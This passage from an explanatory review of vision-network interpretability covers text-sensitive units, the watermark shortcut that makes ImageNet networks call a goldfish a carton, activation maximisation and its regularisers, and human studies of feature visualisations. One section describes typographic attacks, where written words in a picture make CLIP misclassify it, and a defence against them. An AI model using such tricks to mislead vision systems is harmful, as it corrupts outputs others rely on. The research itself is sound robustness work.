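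Experiments with random strings come closest to testing the first two rows. *DORA* (2022) describes a test for single elements of a network that uses pairs of photographs, identical except for a random string of Chinese or Latin characters on one of them. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, extended the test to Hindi characters and digits. They placed seven random symbols, in font size 30, at a random position on each of 998 ImageNet photographs scaled to 224×224 pixels. They drew the letters and characters from the 20 most common in each language.

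They then measured how well each output or unit separated the marked pictures from the clean ones. Their score, AUC ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked picture produces a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 means the string makes no consistent difference, and 1 means every marked picture produces a higher value than every clean one. A score of 0 is as informative as 1, because it means the string reliably lowers the value.

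Across 20 networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, the outputs that best separated the pictures did so much more reliably for Chinese strings than for Latin, Hindi or digit strings. For those three, the best classes, such as "web site" and "book jacket", had a natural connection to text. Random strings rarely spell anything, so these outputs do not depend on whole words. Hindi is probably rare in ImageNet, and a response to it is weak evidence that Latin letter shapes are not the only ones that matter.

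The high scores for Chinese are harder to interpret. Chinese characters pack more strokes into a given space than Latin letters do, which fits the dense-stroke reading. But the script is not new to these networks, because many ImageNet photographs carry Chinese watermarks, faint writing laid over a picture to identify its source.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, compared the effects of different text in the same script. They laid semi-transparent characters over ImageNet's validation photographs and measured how much the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, fell. Six complex Chinese characters lowered accuracy by 26.6 percentage points, while the characters for the numbers one to six, which have far fewer strokes, lowered it by 6.1. Korean lowered it by 12.3 points. The English word "shortcut" lowered it by 6.4 points and the first 12 letters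 of the alphabet by 5.5, so spelling a real word made little difference.

The gap between the two Chinese strings fits the dense-stroke reading, since the script and the number of characters are the same. Li and colleagues suggest instead that complex characters look more like the watermarks in the training images. Dense characters also hide more of the picture. Testing an invented script with equally complex characters would help show whether familiarity or density explains the gap, but it would not rule out the effect of hiding the picture, because those characters would cover just as much of it.

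None of these experiments measured the text units on conv4 and conv5. The accuracy figures are for a whole network, and Bykov and colleagues tested only the outputs and the layer just before them. The results make it plausible that a text unit would respond to meaningless strings and foreign scripts, but they do not show this for any unit in the middle of a network.

The InceptionV1 caption is the only evidence that the unit responds to rivets. The unit may be polysemantic, responding separately to writing and to metalwork. It may respond to a single pattern that writing and rivets share, a line of small contrasting marks. Or the caption writer may have seen a synthetic image that resembled both and been unable to tell which it showed. One of the six units that Girshick and colleagues show responds to dog faces and arrays of dots, so a regular pattern of dots can activate a unit with no known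 connection to text. Testing the InceptionV1 unit on photographs of riveted steel without lettering would be an easy next step.

### How a watermark turns a goldfish into a carton

Sensitivity to print helps a classifier when the print belongs to the object, as it does on a menu, but can cause errors when the print is there for some other reason. The best-known case in ImageNet is the class "carton" (a cardboard box). Li and colleagues found that many of its training photographs have a Chinese watermark across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has such a watermark, and ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% accuracy over all classes.

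*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes the same shortcut in VGG-16. It adds that carton photographs often have a domain name or timestamp in the bottom right corner, so the network may have had more than one kind of printed text to rely on.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues added the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times to every photograph in the validation set. ResNet-50 then classified a goldfish as a carton, and its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The table shows five of the networks they tested. ViT stands for vision transformer, a newer design that divides a picture into patches and does not rely on convolutional layers. CLIP is a network trained on pictures and their captions.

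| Network | Accuracy without watermark | Change in accuracy with watermark, all classes | Change for cartons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 points | +34 points |
| MAE ViT-H/14, trained on ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 points | +30 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.5% | −4.4 points | +12 points |
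| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 77.9% | −3.6 points | +16 points |

The last column is the most convincing evidence of a learned association, because covering part of a carton with writing should not make it easier to recognise. A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence, since the writing could have covered something important. With 50 validation photographs per class, a gain of 40 percentage points means 20 more cartons recognised correctly. The smaller gains are less certain, because 12 points correspond to only six photographs.

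The first three rows also show that the overall loss of accuracy and the carton association can vary separately. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 are about equally accurate on clean pictures, but the watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by three times as many points, while their gains on cartons were similar. Another ResNet-50 was trained on photographs with repainted surfaces, the method Geirhos and colleagues used to reduce reliance on texture. It lost less accuracy overall (17.3 points) than the standard version but gained even more on cartons (52 points), so the training did not remove this network's response to the watermark.

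In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a misleading feature *harmful* when it is enough to make a network predict a class with no object of that class in the picture. The goldfish meets this definition. A watermark can also affect classes other than "carton". Bykov and colleagues found that "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" responded to Chinese strings, and that as many as 285 of GoogLeNet's 1,000 outputs were sensitive to them. Some outputs in the 20 networks consistently fell when Chinese writing was present.

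In the layer just before the outputs, DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet each had at least several units that separated the marked pictures from the clean ones almost perfectly, with scores above 0.95 or below 0.05. The sensitivity appears to be concentrated in few units. Bykov and colleagues trained a new output layer on DenseNet-161 for a different set of photographs. Leaving out the most sensitive 0.5% of the layer's inputs greatly reduced the new outputs' dependence on Chinese writing, and leaving out as many as 10% did not significantly affect accuracy.

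A person could correctly describe such a unit as responding to Chinese writing and still not foresee the goldfish error, because the error depends on the weights that connect the unit to "carton". Those weights reflect which photographs happened to have watermarks.

### CLIP and the meaning of written words

The wording of printed text seems to matter little for the ImageNet networks, but it matters for CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the written names of the possible classes. Captions for photographs of shop signs, labels and book covers often repeat words visible in the picture, so a network that can recognize some of those words will match captions better.

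*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes a unit that responds both to images of Spider-Man and to the word "spider", one of several that OpenAI researchers examined in a convolutional version of CLIP. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a finance unit, number 1330, that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". "Polysemantic" would be a poor description of this unit, because piggy banks and dollar signs are related in meaning even though they look nothing alike. The unit also responds to objects with no writing on them, and only to particular writing, so it would be misleading to call it a "text" unit.

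If the Spider-Man unit responds to the word, rearranging the word's letters should lower the activation even though every letter and stroke is still there. This prediction does not follow from any of the three readings in the earlier table. The finance unit is less useful for this test because "$$$" is one symbol repeated, so rearranging it changes nothing.

A response to text can also override the rest of the picture. OpenAI reports that activating the finance unit with dollar signs could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes how CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a dog with the word "pizza" in the picture as a pizza. OpenAI calls these *typographic attacks*. They differ from the carton error because the wrong answer depends on the text's meaning. The ImageNet networks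 tend towards "carton" when shown dense Chinese characters, whether or not the characters have anything to do with boxes.

CLIP can make both kinds of error. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points in the watermark test, even though it wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of up to two billion captioned images that other groups have used to train versions of CLIP. Using a much larger dataset had therefore not removed the association between cartons and watermarks.

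The networks in these experiments date from 2012 to 2022, but many large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, still use CLIP-type networks to process images. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that misleading writing in a picture still affects current models of this kind. The paper identifies components of vision transformers that carry a disproportionate share of the information about written words. Intervening on those components, without further training, made object classification substantially more robust and improved the answers that several leading vision-language models gave about pictures with misleading writing.

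*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that current vision-language models can also miss text, reading only one layer of lettering when a picture contains two legible layers.

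## Computing an image that excites the unit

To test whether a unit responds to wrinkles rather than clothing, a researcher needs pictures that contain one without the other, and the dataset may have few of them. *Activation maximisation* avoids this problem by computing a synthetic image that excites the unit instead of searching the dataset for one.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed the method because they saw problems with top images. It was unclear how many images to keep for each unit or how to combine them, and hard to tell by eye which parts of an image had caused the activation. They searched all possible pictures instead:

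x* = argmax a_i(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the picture written as a list of pixel values, a_i(x) is the activation of unit i, and argmax means the x that makes the activation largest. The length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a fixed length ρ, increasing the picture's contrast alone could often raise the activation. For a first-layer unit, which takes a weighted sum of pixels, the solution is the unit's filter, scaled to length ρ.

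Deeper units have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues searched for the image iteratively. They started from random pixels and computed the gradient ∂a_i/∂x, which measures how the activation changes with each pixel. They then moved the image slightly in the direction of the gradient, rescaled it to the average norm of the training images, and repeated the process until the activation hardly rose. The gradient comes from the same backward pass used in training, but this method updates the pixels and keeps the weights fixed.

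The networks in these experiments were small and trained without labels, some on handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels and others on 12×12 patches of natural photographs. Erhan and colleagues ran the search nine times per unit from different random pictures, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units in its layer, and most patterns were fairly specific to their own unit. But with patches of 20×20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single best pattern. They suspected that it had worked before only because the pictures were so simple. A 12×12 patch has 144 pixel values, while a colour picture for the 2015 network has 154,587.

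Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a network trained on ImageNet. They searched for the image x that maximised the score of a class minus a penalty, λ‖x‖², which grows with the size of the pixel values. They used the raw score rather than the probability computed from it, because the probability of one class can also rise when the scores of the others fall. The resulting images were understandable, though several aspects of a class appeared in a single image.

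Yosinski and colleagues wrote the general problem as

x* = argmax (a_i(x) − R(x))

where R(x) is any penalty on unnatural pictures. In practice they replaced the penalty with an operation r that makes the picture slightly more natural after every step:

x ← r(x + η ∂a_i/∂x)

The number η sets the step size. This form is more flexible because r need not correspond to any penalty R. Both R and r are called *regularisers*, and most later work on the method has gone into choosing them.

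### Why fine patterns take over

Without a regulariser, the computed image fills with high-frequency patterns, in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as in television static. These patterns activate the unit strongly but contain nothing a person would recognise.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest that the cause lies in how the network combines coarse and fine detail. Natural photographs contain much more contrast in broad areas of light and dark than in fine detail, so first-layer units for coarse edges tend to have higher activations than those for fine edges. Average activation was 90 for the five coarsest edge filters and 5.4 for the five finest. A second-layer unit that gives both kinds equal influence therefore needs weights about 17 times larger on the fine filters. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it changes the fine detail much more than the coarse.

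Another likely cause, according to *Feature Visualization*, is that pooling steps and filters that move several pixels at a time create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. In AlexNet's first layer, 11-pixel-wide filters move four pixels at a time, so three of every four pixels along each row lie under three filter positions and the fourth lies under only two. In two dimensions, some pixels therefore affect nine activations of a first-layer unit and others only four. This alone makes the gradient uneven from pixel to pixel, whatever the unit responds to.

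The problem persists in newer networks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) reports that optimising pixels directly often produces noisy, high-frequency artefacts, and compares the results to illusions that do not occur in natural images. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the same artefacts when the target is a combination of units.

### The four regularisers of 2015

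Yosinski and colleagues tested four operations, each aimed at a different fault.

*Decay* multiplies every pixel value by 1 − θ, where θ is a small number. Large values shrink more than small ones, so a few extreme pixels cannot dominate the picture. Because the researchers subtract the average training image before a picture enters the network, a value of zero means the average colour at that position, not black.

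*Blur* replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. This nearly erases a checkerboard of single pixels but barely changes a broad patch of colour. Blurring is slow, so the researchers applied it only every few steps. It is a particular problem for the wrinkle unit, because fine creases are also high-frequency patterns. *Feature Visualization* notes that penalties of this kind also discourage real edges.

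*Clipping by norm* sets the faintest pixels to zero to leave only the main object. Almost every pixel has some effect on the activation, so after many steps patterns appear across the whole picture, even where they contribute very little. The researchers computed each pixel's norm across red, green and blue and clipped those below a chosen percentile.

*Clipping by contribution* removes the pixels that matter least to the activation, however bright they are. The researchers estimated each pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient, adding the results for the three colours and ignoring the sign of the total. Measuring the contributions directly would mean setting each pixel to zero in turn, running the network again and noting the change, which takes 51,529 runs per picture.

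A regulariser can also spoil the picture if it is too strong, so the researchers tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four after looking at the results:

| Setting | Decay per step | Blur width | Steps between blurs | Clipped by norm | Clipped by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.5 | 4 | Faintest 50% | None |
| 2 | 0.3 | None | – | Faintest 20% | None |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | None | None |
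| 4 | None | 0.5 | 4 | None | Lowest 90% |

The researchers preferred the third setting and used it for the pictures they print of convolutional units. This setting uses blur and a very weak decay, with no clipping. They chose the settings because the pictures looked recognisable, so the selection partly explains why the printed pictures are recognisable.

Later researchers added other regularisers. *Total variation* penalises differences between neighbouring pixels but preserves sharp edges better than blur does. *Jitter* shifts the image by a random amount before each step. A checkerboard that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the filters loses its effect after a shift of one pixel, but a crease still excites the unit. *Feature Visualization* combines shifts of up to 16 pixels with slight scaling and rotations of up to five degrees. *SALVE* (2025) uses total variation,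 a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations to visualise features that a sparse autoencoder, a second network, has extracted from the first network's activations.

### A wrinkle unit with two inputs

A very small example shows why activation maximisation can separate features that always occur together in the dataset. Suppose that a picture consists of just two numbers. The first, x₁, stands for wrinkles, and the second, x₂, for a garment's outline. A pure wrinkle unit has weights (1, 0), so its activation, leaving out the rectifier, is

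a(x) = 1·x₁ + 0·x₂ = x₁

The gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. With a step size of 1 and a decay of 0.1, the search starts at (0, 0) and proceeds as follows:

- Step 1: 0.9 × (0 + 1, 0) = (0.9, 0)
- Step 2: 0.9 × (0.9 + 1, 0) = (1.71, 0)
- Step 3: 0.9 × (1.71 + 1, 0) = (2.439, 0)

After n steps, x₁ is 9(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which approaches 9, while the outline stays at zero. The picture stops changing at (9, 0) because the gradient adds 1 and the decay removes it.

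If every image in the dataset contained wrinkles and outline in equal amounts, up to (8, 8), the unit's top image would be (8, 8), a complete wrinkled garment, and no other image in the dataset would show that the outline is irrelevant. The synthetic image would still contain no garment, because the update uses only the unit's weights, and the weight on the outline is zero. *Feature Visualization* makes the general point that optimisation separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them.

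The starting picture can matter, though. If the search begins at the photograph (8, 8), only the decay makes the outline fade, not the gradient. At a decay of 0.1, the outline falls to 0.04 after 50 steps. At 0.0001, the value in the third setting above, it would take about 6,900 steps to fall by half.

The example also assumes that training has produced a pure wrinkle unit, and confounded data may prevent this. Suppose that wrinkles and outline are equal in every training picture, and that the later layers need an activation equal to that shared amount. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then all give the correct activation on every training picture, so the training error is the same for all three. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so two inputs that are always equal cause equal changes. If both weights start near zero, they end near (0.5, 0.5), and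 the synthetic image approaches (4.5, 4.5).

If wrinkles and garments always appeared together in the training set, the unit may have learned to respond to both. The computed image will then contain a garment because the garment's outline raises the activation. Activation maximisation can show a person that a feature only accompanies what excites the unit, but it cannot undo an association the network has learned. In practice the features are rarely inseparable, and smooth shirts and creased curtains in the training set give the network some reason to treat wrinkles and garments differently.

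A regulariser can bring the garment back as well, even when the unit's weights are (1, 0). Suppose that the researcher wants realistic pictures and penalises any difference between wrinkles and outline, since the two go together in photographs:

R(x) = 0.05(x₁² + x₂²) + 0.05(x₁ − x₂)²

The best picture is then about (6.7, 3.3), so a faint garment appears although the unit does not respond to it. Decay and blur cannot add a garment because they contain no information about garments. A regulariser learned from photographs can, and *Feature Visualization* warns that with such regularisers it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the regulariser.

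### Google's dumbbells

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, describes what looks like a real case of a network learning two confounded features. The researchers computed pictures for the class "dumbbell", using a constraint that made neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in photographs. The four pictures they published show dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

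A rule about neighbouring pixels contains no information about arms, so the arms very probably came from the network's weights. In the two-number example, this would be a unit with a positive weight on both features. The pictures do not show how large the weight on arms is, because even a small positive weight would make arms appear if the search ran long enough. The post gives no count of training photographs with and without arms. Testing the network on a photograph of a dumbbell lying on the floor would show whether it can recognise one without an arm.

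The arms in the dumbbell pictures are clearly a mistake because we know the "dumbbell" output is supposed to detect dumbbells. A conv5 unit has no intended meaning, so if its synthetic images showed arms holding dumbbells, a researcher couldn't call the arms a mistake and would have to include them in the unit's name.

### Why one synthetic image is not enough

For the pure wrinkle unit in the example, every search ends at (9, 0), wherever it starts. Real units combine their inputs in more complicated ways, and different searches can end at different pictures.

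Suppose that x₁ now stands for a dog face and x₂ for a flower, and that a unit's activation is the larger of x₁ and 0.6·x₂. Following the gradient then increases only the feature that currently sets the activation. If x₁ and x₂ start at random values between 0 and 1, x₁ starts larger than 0.6·x₂ in 70% of searches, which end at (9, 0), a dog face with an activation of 9. The other 30% end at (0, 5.4), a flower with an activation of about 3.2. The chance that nine searches all produce dog faces is 0.7^9, or about 4%, so nine synthetic images would probably include a flower even if none of the nine top photographs did.

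Keeping the weaker results is important. Erhan and colleagues kept only the run with the highest activation for each unit, which would discard every flower in this example. Yosinski and colleagues instead provide nine synthetic images for each unit, each computed from a different random starting picture, and suggest that the variation among them shows which changes the unit tolerates.

Random starts may still lead to nearly identical pictures, so *Feature Visualization* optimises several images at once and rewards them for being different. For each image a, it computes a table G_a with one entry for every pair of units in a layer. To fill in an entry, it multiplies the two units' activation maps position by position and adds up the results, so the entry is large when both units are active in the same places. The search then maximises the activations together with a *diversity term*:

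C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of two tables, which is 1 when they are proportional and smaller otherwise. Because of the minus sign, similar images lower the total.

An ordinary synthetic image for unit 143 in layer 4a of InceptionV1 contains two eyes and edges that curve downwards, so a person might say that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, but they all have the texture of fur. The article reports that photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed that the unit responds to this texture. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

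The first reading was wrong in the same way that "clothing" is wrong for a wrinkle unit, but here a synthetic image caused the error. Optimisation excluded features that merely accompany fur in the dataset, but it produced only one of the arrangements of fur that can excite the unit. The photograph of the spoon is better evidence than another synthetic image would have been, because it is a real image of fur-like texture without a dog.

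*Feature Visualization* reports that the diversity term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and can make images differ in unnatural ways. An eye that appears in only one of several diverse images is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes. For unit 55 in layer 4e, the diverse images show cats, foxes and cars. No single object name covers all three, so the unit is probably polysemantic.

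Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, took a different approach and used photographs to choose the starting pictures. For a hidden unit, their method works as follows:

1. Find the 1,000 images, or image patches, that most activate the unit among the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set.
2. Describe each one by the activations of all the units in the same layer. For a convolutional layer, use the activations at a single position.
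3. Reduce these descriptions to two numbers per image, so that similar images lie close together on a flat map.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and start one search from each average.

The method produced clearly different pictures for many outputs. For "bell pepper" it produced red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups, whereas earlier methods tended to mix them in one image. Units in the first two convolutional layers had no noticeably different facets, but facets became more varied from the third layer onwards.

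For the wrinkle unit, a thousand images could include enough curtains or paper bags to form their own cluster. But the researcher chooses the number of clusters, and a small group may end up in a larger one.

Starting from photographs also loses part of the appeal of activation maximisation, because the result can reflect the photographs as well as the unit. Nguyen and colleagues found that for convolutional units and outputs, the search tends to stay near its starting image. When they started a search for "milk can" from an average image with a blurry brown surface, the result was a milk can on a table. The unit may respond to tables, or the search may have kept the original layout. Likewise, a search that starts from the average of 15 photographs of clothing could produce a garment even for a unit that responds only to wrinkles, because the gradient would not remove the outline. A second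 search from random pixels would help show whether the garment came from the unit or from the starting image.

Even starting the search from varied images did not establish what one unit in the first fully connected layer responds to. The search produced something like a turtle wearing goggles whether it began from faces, cars or sea creatures. The photographs that activated the unit included turtles, scuba divers and sharks, but also bells, human faces and trucks. Nguyen and colleagues thought it might respond to several unrelated concepts, to underwater scenes, or to a curved outline roughly like that of goggles. They could not decide between these explanations even after applying deconvolution and another method for locating the relevant pixels.

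### The cougar and the wires

Activation maximisation can also start from a photograph and exaggerate whatever in it excites the unit. Singla and Feizi (2021) used it this way in *Salient Imagenet* to look for features that a network relies on but that are not part of the object, such as the fingers in a photograph of a plaster.

They examined a ResNet-50 in which each value just before the outputs is the average of one convolutional unit's activation map. For each unit, they collected the five images that activated it most among those the network assigned to a given class. They stretched the unit's activation map to the size of each image and laid it on top as a *heatmap*, with the most active region in red. The heatmap was usually meant to show which part of the image mattered.

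In one photograph of a cougar behind wires, the red region covered both the animal and the wires. The maps in ResNet-50's last layer have only 7×7 positions for a standard input of 224×224 pixels, so each position corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, too coarse to separate a thin wire from the fur behind it. Singla and Feizi then changed the photograph in 25 steps of gradient ascent, with a limit on the total change. From the result, they concluded that the unit responded to the wires and not the cougar.

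The optimised picture could distinguish the wires from the cougar because the gradient changes features that raise the activation but gives no push to strengthen features that don't, even when both are in the same place. The two-number example worked the same way, with wrinkles instead of wires and a garment instead of a cougar. The cougar is still visible because it was in the original photograph, so the evidence is the difference between that photograph and the optimised picture.

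Singla and Feizi needed no blur or clipping because they had used *adversarial training*, which makes small changes to each training picture, chosen to increase the network's error as much as possible, and trains the network to classify the changed picture correctly. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that plain gradient ascent on such networks produces easily recognisable features. On ordinary networks, it often returned a picture that resembled its starting point or contained no recognisable pattern. Training a network to ignore small changes to the pixels makes gradient ascent less likely to produce the fine patterns that spoil pictures from ordinary networks.

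The wires are therefore good evidence about a unit in the adversarially trained network, but an ordinary ResNet-50 may have no matching unit. They are also a single example, chosen to illustrate the method. Singla and Feizi showed paid workers heatmaps and optimised pictures for 1,160 pairs of a unit and a class, but the workers rarely mentioned the optimised pictures in their written reasons. To confirm the reading, a researcher could measure this unit's activation for wires with no cougar behind them, and for the cougar with the wires painted out.

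## How far synthetic images can be trusted

A few striking examples, such as the wires in front of the cougar, cannot show how often synthetic images lead people to the right reading of a unit. Researchers, most of them in Tübingen, Germany, measured this by showing people synthetic images for a unit and asking them to predict how it would respond to photographs.

### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

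*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested units of InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs from ImageNet's validation set, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom, and picked the one they thought activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

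Reference images at the sides of the screen were the only clue to what the unit responds to. The main version used 18, nine with very high activations and nine with very low ones. Some trials used synthetic references, computed with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and others used photographs. The first experiment also included trials without references. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

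| Experiment | Participants | Units | No references | Synthetic references | Photographs as references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, all familiar with such networks | 45 | Close to 50% | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
| Second | 23, of whom 10 were experts | 80 | Not tested | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 |

Synthetic images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. This surprised the researchers, who had included photographs only as a simple comparison. In the first experiment, participants made more than twice as many errors with synthetic images as with photographs, and even when correct, they were about 3.7 seconds slower and less confident. Experts did no better than lay people. Accuracy was only slightly higher for units hand-picked for their readable pictures than for random ones, and the difference was not significant. However, the test included only nine hand-picked units, so it could have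 missed a modest difference.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test whether larger or newer networks have more readable units. More than 1,900 crowdworkers did the task for 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images.

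Neither a network's size nor its training data made a practical difference. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for InceptionV1. Photographs were also more helpful than synthetic images in every network tested with both. The researchers made no synthetic images for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method. Accuracy with synthetic images was substantially higher for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, which fits the cleaner pictures that Engstrom and colleagues got from such networks. Photographs were still far more helpful for the adversarially trained network.

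The researchers could not test the largest vision model of the time, which had 22 billion parameters, because its weights were not public. They doubt that it would have changed their conclusion. Their scores also cover only single units. If a network represents features by combinations of units, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, its units could be hard to interpret individually even though the combinations are not.

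Both kinds of reference helped people recognise a unit's most extreme images but were much less useful for predicting its response to slightly weaker ones. For two networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. That is still a strong response, which only about 12,800 photographs in a set of 1.28 million would exceed. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with synthetic images. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so the strongest responses did not appear to be a special case.

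### How the wrong name can earn a high score

These results do not show which references would help a person tell wrinkles from clothing, because the task seldom requires it. Suppose again that 95% of strongly wrinkled patches lie on clothing, and that the weakly activating photograph never shows clothing. A participant who thinks the wrinkle unit detects clothing will choose correctly whenever the other photograph shows clothing, and will have to guess in the remaining 5% of trials. The expected accuracy is

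0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

A participant with the right name would score 100%, so the wrong name lowers the score by only 2.5 percentage points, which is about the experiments' margin of error.

Confounding may even have contributed to the photographs' advantage. Someone who has seen nine photographs of shirts can match them to another shirt, while someone who has seen a synthetic image of bare creases has to recognise the creases and then find them in a cluttered photograph. The synthetic image gives better information about what causes the response but makes the experimental task harder. The published accuracies don't show how much of the gap this explains.

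Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that photographs had an unfair advantage in a test on photographs. They replied that such methods are meant to explain how units behave on natural inputs. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict responses to more pictures from the same collection. But naming a unit "wrinkles" also implies how it will respond to unusual pictures, such as a smooth shirt or a crumpled bag, and the task seldom includes such pictures.

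### Covering part of the picture

Comments on the first study, including some from Chris Olah, a co-author of *Feature Visualization*, prompted a second study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), according to its project page. This time Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict the effect of a change to the picture.

Participants saw a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1, along with two copies, each with a square of 90×90 pixels covering a different place. The researchers had put one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more strongly. The study involved 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers, with 50 workers for each of five conditions:

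- nine synthetic images;
- nine photographs;
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images;
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important square;
- no references.

Synthetic images improved accuracy slightly, but no more than photographs did. Accuracy was 67% ± 4 with synthetic images, 60% ± 3 with no references, and 66% or 67% with the other three kinds of reference.

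Even the gain over no references looks small compared with what a person can achieve using a rule that ignores the unit. Always choosing the copy whose square covered less of the main object gave 63% accuracy, and so did always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. Misunderstanding the task probably does not explain the low scores, since the two researchers, who had designed the task, scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowdworkers. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, so in some trials the difference may have been too small to judge.

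The researchers had in mind confounded features, such as a dog's eye and its whole face. It is hard to tell from photographs which of the two a unit responds to. But a 90-pixel square covers about 16% of InceptionV1's usual 224-by-224-pixel input, so a square over a dog's eye will often hide much of the face as well.

Similarly, with wrinkles, the square that lowers the activation most will hide the deepest creases together with the cloth they are in, while the other square may cover a piece of wall. Someone who thinks the unit responds to clothing and someone who thinks it responds to wrinkles would then both predict higher activation for the copy with the wall covered. Their predictions would differ only if the squares separated creases from cloth, for example if one covered a creased sleeve and the other a smooth part of the same shirt. The researchers acknowledge that squares of a fixed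 size and shape limit how precisely the task can isolate the part of the image responsible for the activation.

### A task that would require the right name

To separate the two readings, a researcher could show participants reference images for the wrinkle unit and then ask them to choose between a smooth shirt and a crumpled paper bag. Participants who think the unit responds to wrinkles would always correctly choose the bag, and those who think it responds to clothing would always choose the shirt. The difference in accuracy between the two readings would grow from 2.5 percentage points in the original task to 100.

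Running both pictures through the network would supply the correct answers. The test should also include units that do respond to clothing, because otherwise participants could score well by always choosing the less obvious picture. Participants should get no feedback during the trials, since a few corrections would teach them what the reference images had not. With 200 independent answers for each kind of reference, two standard errors would be about seven percentage points, small enough to detect a large advantage for synthetic images. If optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what only accompanies the cause, participants should do better with synthetic images than with photographs on this test, even though they did worse with them in the original task.

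None of the three experiments used such pairs. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a related test that separated curves from the clocks that often contain them, but it measured the unit's responses rather than people's predictions.

### Whether the network processes synthetic images as it does photographs

People may struggle with synthetic images because the pictures are unfamiliar. The images may also activate a unit in an unusual way. For example, a cat photograph might activate the "cat" output through units for fur, ears and paws, while a synthetic image activates it through different units. The synthetic image would then be a poor guide to how the network recognises cats.

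Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this in an ordinary InceptionV1. They computed synthetic images for the network's outputs, because each output has a known class. In every layer, they then measured how similarly two pictures activated the units, using a rank correlation, which is high when the two pictures put the units in nearly the same order from most to least active. They compared three kinds of pair:

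- two photographs of the same class, with average correlation r_same;
- two photographs of different classes, with average correlation r_diff;
- a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class, with average correlation r_syn.

They put the results on a common scale, which amounts to

s = (r_syn − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A score of 1 means that a synthetic cat resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does. A score of 0 means that it resembles the cat photograph no more than a pizza photograph does. If the cat photograph's correlations in some layer were 0.50 with another cat photograph, 0.30 with the pizza and 0.34 with the synthetic cat (invented figures), the score would be (0.34 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.2.

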